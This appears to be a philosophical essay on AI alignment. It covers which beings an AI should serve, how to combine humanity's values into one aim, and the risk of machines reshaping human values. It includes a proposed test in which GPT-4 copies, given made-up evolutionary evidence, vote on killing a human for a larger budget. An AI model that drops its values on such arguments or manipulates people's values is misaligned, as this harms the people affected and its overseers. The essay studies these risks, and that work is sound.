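Suppose the humans now learn that half of the Elders are machines, which engineers designed long ago to live among the others. Dearnaley's series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* asks which beings an AI should serve, and proposes what he calls evolved-sapience chauvinism. Intelligent beings that evolved have moral standing, and well-designed constructed ones do not. His reasons are roughly these:

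1. Evolution gives living things interests of their own, because those that look after themselves and their young leave more descendants.
2. Social animals evolve norms such as fairness for dealing with others who also have interests.
3. A constructed agent need not have any interests of its own. Competent makers will design it to care only about them and their society.
4. An agent like this will not want moral standing, so people should not give it any.

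For Dearnaley, a being's standing does not depend on what it is made of. Silicon creatures that had evolved would have standing, as would a human mind copied into a computer.

He says that he uses "ought" only as an engineer does, for what serves an aim, and not in the sense that carries moral authority. In a comment on *Evolution and Ethics*, he also accepts that the difference in standing holds within the ethics of evolved beings. He does not claim that it holds from every point of view.

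Dearnaley nevertheless argues that treating constructed agents as moral equals is maladaptive, because it applies a strategy for living with potential allies to agents that people could have designed to help them. He thinks doing so could lead to human extinction if the agents were very capable.

Something is maladaptive if it tends to result in fewer descendants, but that is not in itself a reason to avoid it, as with the woman who adopted three orphans. Dearnaley gets from the biology to his advice by adding an aim that almost everyone has, that humanity should not die out. The advice then makes sense, but it depends on how dangerous the agents are, and evolution is no longer needed to support it. The evolved Elders might be more dangerous than the constructed ones.

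Danger is also a better reason to deny someone power than to ignore their suffering. One reader suggested that constructed minds could have a single right, to be stored safely until civilisation could look after them properly. Dearnaley worries about giving votes to minds that can copy themselves. The reader's side of the discussion included a good answer, which is that copying causes the problem whatever the mind's origin, since it would be just as unfair to give a vote to every copy of a human mind, which Dearnaley counts as evolved.

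His fourth premise is plausible for agents that feel nothing and want only to serve, because it is hard to see how moral standing would benefit them. But someone can have a claim to moral standing without asking for it. A woman whose parents taught her that her pain was unimportant might never complain, but most people would think her pain mattered. The third premise also covers only agents whose makers were competent and wanted servants. If the constructed Elders enjoy company and dread death, they have interests of their own, whatever their makers intended.

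Origin is therefore at best a clue to what a being is like. Two Elders might have the same memories, fears and hopes, though one hatched from an egg and the other was built in a factory. Anyone who cares about the first because it can suffer will find it hard to explain why the second should not count. The second Elder could also keep a bargain just as well as the first, so it would still count if Dearnaley said that moral standing depends on being a possible ally.

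Carlsmith raises a related worry that aliens might have a test of consciousness humans would fail. The Elders might likewise decide that only beings raised by a whole community deserve moral concern. The humans would answer that who raised them has nothing to do with whether they can suffer, and the Elder from the factory could say the same about how it came to exist.

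## How many people's values could be made into one aim

Humanity does not have a single aim, although the humans who met the Elders bargained as if it did. Human societies rank the same values differently, and two well-informed sisters can disagree about whether to report their brother. A civilisation that wants to act on human values therefore needs a way to turn billions of people's wishes into one decision.

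Suppose the Elders offer the humans another planet, but will take it unless the humans agree within ten years how to use it. Forests of giant moss grow there and nowhere else. The humans are considering three policies. The Cities policy would cover the whole planet with cities and kill the moss. Split would put towns and farms on one continent and leave the rest wild. Reserve would admit only a few visitors. The table shows how three groups score these policies out of 10. All three groups score losing the planet at 0.

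| Group | Share of humanity | Cities | Split | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 55% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Farmers | 25% | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Watchers, who love the moss | 20% | 1 | 5 | 10 |

### Voting and bargaining

A majority vote uses only each person's first choice. The Builders have 55% of the votes, so Cities wins, although Split would suit the Builders fairly well and the other two groups much better.

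Adding up the scores uses more information. If each group counts in proportion to its size, Cities gets 6.45, Split 6.05 and Reserve 3.55. But the Watchers might say they feel twice as strongly as everyone else, so their scores should count double. Split would then beat Cities by 7.05 to 6.65. The table doesn't show whether a Watcher's 10 is worth the same as a Builder's 10.

Bargaining needs no such comparison. One standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the groups' gains over having no agreement and selects the policy with the largest product. Here the products are 10 × 3 × 1 = 30 for Cities, 6 × 7 × 5 = 210 for Split and 1 × 4 × 10 = 40 for Reserve, so Split wins. If the Watchers doubled their scores, all three products would double and Split would still win.

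The result of bargaining reflects who has power as well as what people want, because it depends heavily on what each side would get without an agreement. If the Builders owned all the spaceships and could build their cities even if everyone else objected, they would get 10 without a deal, so they would refuse Split, which gives them 6.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Voting and bargaining both start from what people want now, which may depend on mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed starting from what people would want if they understood more. He was trying to specify the aim people should give a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and he did not want its programmers to choose for everyone else.

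He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instructions without really helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity, roughly as follows:

1. Model the mind of every living human being.
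2. Work out what each of them would want with more knowledge and a greater ability to think.
3. Allow for how they wish they were different. Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred, while believing that hatred never justifies killing and hoping to become less hateful. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it is not part of his volition.
4. Work out how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together".
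5. Look for wishes that many of the resulting people share and few oppose. Act on those, and leave other questions open.

Yudkowsky says that when people's values are combined in the last step, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Suppose the Builders want cities because they expect the human population to double, when it will actually shrink. Once they know this, they score Cities at 4, Split at 7 and Reserve at 3, so 80% of humanity prefers Split. Suppose also that Builders and Farmers would have learned to love the moss if they had grown up among Watchers. All three groups would then prefer Reserve. So the same people would get Cities from a vote, Split from bargaining and Reserve from extrapolation.

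The Builders could object that they have never wanted a reserve. They could add that they outnumber the Watchers, so the Watchers might have learned to love skyscrapers if the two groups had grown up together. One person's reflection can lead to different conclusions depending on which books they read first. When billions of people influence one another, the result can vary in many more ways.

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He called the unpredictability of the result "spread" and the difficulty of explaining it to people today "distance". He thought the machine should do less as spread and distance increase, and that it should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake,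 but would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, a good chance that the Builders would come to love the moss would count heavily against Cities, because nobody could bring the moss back.

He meant the procedure only as a first step. Its main job would be to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a different procedure or nothing at all. Before he finished the essay, he had decided that even his rules about agreement might belong to a later stage. He argued that if people have to compromise on everything, they will also have to compromise on how to stop compromising.

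To argue for including everyone, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building such a machine and are afraid of getting it wrong, and asks what advice he could give them. They would not listen if he told them to consult only atheists, and he would not listen if they told him to consult only Muslims, but both sides could accept the advice to consult everybody. This is a good argument for people who worry about their own mistakes or want to avoid a war over who controls the machine, though it will not persuade someone who simply wants to rule the world.

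The procedure does not guarantee anyone's rights. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind on reflection. The other 80% might then let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or exclude the 20% from all further decisions. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own views on humanity. He considered appointing a Last Judge, who could only accept or reject the predicted outcome. But a judge from America in 1800 might well have rejected America in 2000 because black and white people could marry each other.

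If there is no universal standard, the 20% cannot say that the 80% have failed to meet it, but they are still not obliged to build a machine that would carry out the majority's wishes. Yudkowsky agrees that the programmers may refuse to turn the machine on. He also denies that its results would have any moral authority, and says he would feel no duty to change his opinions to match them.

### Defining human values by how they evolved

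Nobody knows whether extrapolation would lead to a single answer. Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, thinks extrapolation is too vague to rest humanity's survival on, and he wants a definition of human values that scientists could investigate. He proposes defining them as the preferences about outcomes that humans have because they evolved as social animals. These include things individuals want for themselves, such as all the money in the bank, and compromises that let people live together, such as not taking other people's money.

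Under this proposal, researchers would start with evidence about human evolution and psychology and work out which preferences it explains. Dearnaley admits that the field is immature and that many of its current hypotheses are only plausible stories. He expects the work to need a lot of help from AI.

Even a finished science would give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Ignoring ties, there are 24 ways to rank the three policies for the planet and a fourth outcome in which everybody dies. Evolved preferences clearly put everybody's death last, which leaves 6 rankings, one for each possible order of Cities, Split and Reserve. The definition rules out three quarters of the rankings but does not help the humans choose between their three policies.

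Dearnaley accepts this. He expects a flexible species to form different kinds of society in different circumstances, and he thinks evolved preferences do not determine, for example, how to balance individual rights against group cohesion. His definition is more useful as a minimum requirement, because a machine that reliably avoided everything nearly all humans hate would be much safer than one that didn't.

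One reader objected that evolved preferences favour a person's own tribe, and that concern for everyone is a late and strange development. Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it is wise to treat the whole species as the tribe. That is good advice, but people reach it by thinking about what they want in the light of new facts, not from a list of evolved preferences alone.

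He does allow for reflection when evolved preferences no longer suit the way people live. A taste for sugar was useful to foragers but gives many people diabetes today. In such cases, he would have machines discuss with us what we would want if we knew more, thought faster "and also were more evolved", though only up to a point. Being more evolved is a strange condition to include, because in a world with contraception and sperm banks, further evolution might well favour people who long to have as many children as possible, like the fertility doctor who secretly fathered ninety. Someone who wants help with a taste for sugar may not want to acquire that longing.

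### A parliament that acts only on agreement

People or machines that reflect on their values may come across Street's argument and give up some of those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, argue that any plan for giving machines good values has to deal with such arguments, whether or not they are sound. For example, if the aim is what people would want on reflection, it may depend on which values people would keep after learning how they evolved. Such arguments might also undermine people's ideas about whose wishes should count or which procedures are fair.

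Dale and Saad look for a way to limit the damage if a powerful machine accepts a bad argument of this kind. They do not try to settle which of the arguments succeed. They think it is safer for machines to change their values too little than too much, because people can correct many mistakes later if they survive.

Philosophers already used "moral parliament" for a way of making decisions when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates bargain or vote. The members of Dale and Saad's parliament are AI systems with different outlooks, and they can act only if most or all of them agree.

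In one proposed test, three copies of the language model GPT-4 form a parliament. One plays a utilitarian, one a defender of common-sense morality, and one a deontologist, who thinks that some actions are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Each gets made-up evidence that people's belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to its truth. They then vote on whether to kill a human being in return for a slightly larger budget. If the killing requires a unanimous vote, one member who still objects can prevent it.

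This gives more protection the more the members differ. If each of the three has an independent 10% chance of falling for the argument, all three will fall for it only once in a thousand times, but if they share the same weakness, it could happen once in ten. Three copies of one model might easily share a weakness, whatever roles they play. Dale and Saad suggest using members with different designs and training, and perhaps preventing them from talking before they vote.

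They acknowledge that the approach works badly when doing nothing is dangerous, as in driving on a motorway. It would also work badly for the moss planet. If Builders, Farmers and Watchers each had a veto and held out for their first choice, the ten years would run out and the Elders would take the planet, the worst result for all three.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

A common aim would be much easier to find if people came to want the same things after enough thought. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine how likely this is. They believe only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, but they don't think this alone is a reason to despair. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. A very good future might come about the same way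 if most people worked out what was good and were motivated to pursue it.

Engineers in different countries design similar wings because the air is much the same everywhere. But if there is no universal standard of goodness, people who reflect separately have only their shared nature and the facts to bring their values together. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people who start with different values would then be unlikely to end up with the particular ones that a nearly ideal future requires. They also think that if value realism is true, the correct view might be so alien that people who discovered it would not care about it.

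The surveys of what different societies praise are some evidence for convergence. Some disagreements also depend on factual mistakes, like the Builders' mistake about population. But the groups on the moss planet disagree mainly about which values come first, and the surveys did not measure that.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) uses Yudkowsky's own ideas to question how far humans should trust one another's values. He points out that if a machine could ruin the future because its values lacked one part of ours, another person might do the same. In the essay's tagline, he asks who isn't a "paperclipper", an agent like the mind that would turn the universe into paperclips.

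For example, two friends might run a hospital together for forty years and never disagree about how to do it. One cares only about happiness, while the other also wants people's lives to differ from one another. If the first friend controlled a galaxy, she might fill it with copies of the happiest possible person, and the second would think this a terrible waste. They agreed about the hospital only because it served both their aims.

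Their agreement about ordinary life is therefore weak evidence that they would agree about how to use a galaxy. Most people might not differ so much, since humans have far more in common with each other than with a machine built to make paperclips, and few want to fill a galaxy with only one thing. The danger is greatest if a single person or group decides everything. If many people have a share, the second friend can at least use hers as she likes.

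### Trade without agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that partial agreement combined with trade is a more plausible route to a very good future. Human groups can gain from trade because their values differ, like the species that wanted planets and the one that wanted moons. A minority that cares about something most people ignore might be able to get it by giving up little in return.

Trade is less useful when people care about what others do with their share. A Watcher who thinks every moss forest matters will not be satisfied with owning half of them, just as an opponent of slavery would not be satisfied with having no slaves on his own farm. The opponent of slavery can offer to buy other people's slaves and free them, but this may encourage slave owners to capture more.

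Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that threats could cancel the gains from trade or make things worse than they were without trade. For example, a gang with no interest in moss could threaten to burn a forest unless the Watchers paid it. The more the Watchers cared, the more the gang could demand, and each payment would make the next threat more attractive.

Nearly every group values something that others could threaten to destroy, so most groups have a reason to support a ban on such threats. Groups that disagree about the value of cities or moss could support the ban without sharing a common aim. Enforcing it might be difficult, particularly across interstellar distances.

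### Changing human nature

A civilisation that can settle other planets may also be able to change what its members value. Suppose a painless injection would make Farmers and Watchers love cities as much as Builders do. If everyone had it, all three groups would score Cities at 10, and Cities would win under both voting and bargaining. Cities might also win under extrapolation, if it started from people as they were after the injection.

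A government or machine told to do what humans value could succeed by changing what humans value, so that instruction is not enough. Dearnaley discusses this as the mutable values problem in *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*. Powerful machines would affect people's values even without intending to, and nobody could predict the results far in advance. Dearnaley compares this to steering by a magnetic compass in a vehicle that is itself magnetic. He doubts that machines could avoid having such effects, since even simple chess programs have changed how people feel about chess.

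A similar puzzle arises for individuals. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to adopt a child. The first decision depends partly on how much you mind getting wet. Adopting a child may change what you care about, so it is unclear whether you should use your current values or the ones you would have as a parent.

The Watchers hate the idea of the injection now but would be glad of it afterwards. If being glad afterwards were enough to justify a change, it would also justify brainwashing by a cult. But if objecting beforehand were always enough to rule out a change, it would be wrong to argue a racist out of a prejudice he wanted to keep.

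*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, and argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. Some cases are easy to classify. A Watcher who comes to enjoy a city after living there for a year can understand what changed her mind, but she can't if somebody injects her in her sleep. A clever advertising campaign, or a school where all the teachers are Builders, is harder to classify. Any way of drawing the line also depends on values, such as respect for consent, that a second injection could change.

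Dearnaley considers two changes that many people would welcome. First, he supposes that psychopathy is mainly genetic and affects 2–4% of people. The majority would probably choose to prevent it in future children, and after a few generations there would be no psychopaths left to object. Second, people might weaken their tendency to see enemies as less than human. A country that removed this tendency completely might lose wars to one that kept it, so he suggests letting it appear only in response to enemies who have already treated others as less than human. If everyone had this change, the tendency would never be triggered.

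Both changes would probably prevent a lot of suffering. But a majority that can remove psychopathy can also remove people's love of moss, and could then truthfully say that nobody cares what happens to the forests.

Dearnaley tentatively suggests a survival test to prevent values from changing without limit. New values would count only if a population that held them could survive with Stone Age technology. The change to how people see enemies would pass, because he expects groups with it to do better than groups without it. Removing psychopathy would fail unless people also became so good at recognising psychopaths that the trait could not spread again. Until then, machines would have to keep considering what the missing psychopaths would have wanted.

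The test provides a fixed point, but it is hard to see why fitness in the Stone Age should determine whose values count. People who changed themselves to love strangers' children as much as their own might fail the test because, as Stone Age foragers, they would leave fewer descendants than others. That would be a poor reason to ignore what they want.

### Fixing values, letting them drift, or waiting

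A civilisation that permanently fixed its present values to prevent manipulation would have no way to correct its mistakes. If Americans had done this in 1800, they might have made slavery permanent. They would also have had to decide whose values to fix, since slaves and slave owners wanted different things.

Another option is to let each generation live by its own values. People could then correct their ancestors' mistakes, but many small changes could also add up to values that would have horrified the first generation. If each generation kept a random 95% of what the previous one valued, only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) of the original values would remain after 50 generations. Real changes are not this random, and human biology has probably kept some values fairly stable, but it may stop doing so once people can change their biology.

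Without a universal standard, those distant descendants would not have gone wrong in any neutral sense. People today can still care how their descendants turn out, just as parents can hope their children will not become cruel. But if parents controlled everything their children would ever value, the children would have little chance to find out that their parents were wrong.

The remaining option is to postpone irreversible decisions. Yudkowsky recommends this when people's extrapolated wishes diverge, and Dearnaley thinks that evolved human preferences support it, because almost everyone wants to avoid extinction and other permanent mistakes. A civilisation with a long future can also lose little by waiting. In Dearnaley's example, building a machine far more intelligent than humans carries a 10% risk of extinction if it happens in 10 years, but a 5% risk if it happens in 110 years. If humans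 then spread through the galaxy for a million years, he calculates that starting a century late would reduce the total value by only about 0.03%.

People alive now might lose more from the delay, since some of them could die of diseases the machine would have cured. Waiting also requires someone with enough power to stop the Builders from sending their ships early, and that power could be dangerous too.

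It is also not always obvious which decisions are reversible. Even if the Elders' treatment came with a perfect antidote, a mother who had taken the treatment would no longer want to love her own son more than other children. If everyone had taken the treatment, there might be nobody left who wanted the antidote. Some people would have to stay untreated to keep the decision reversible.
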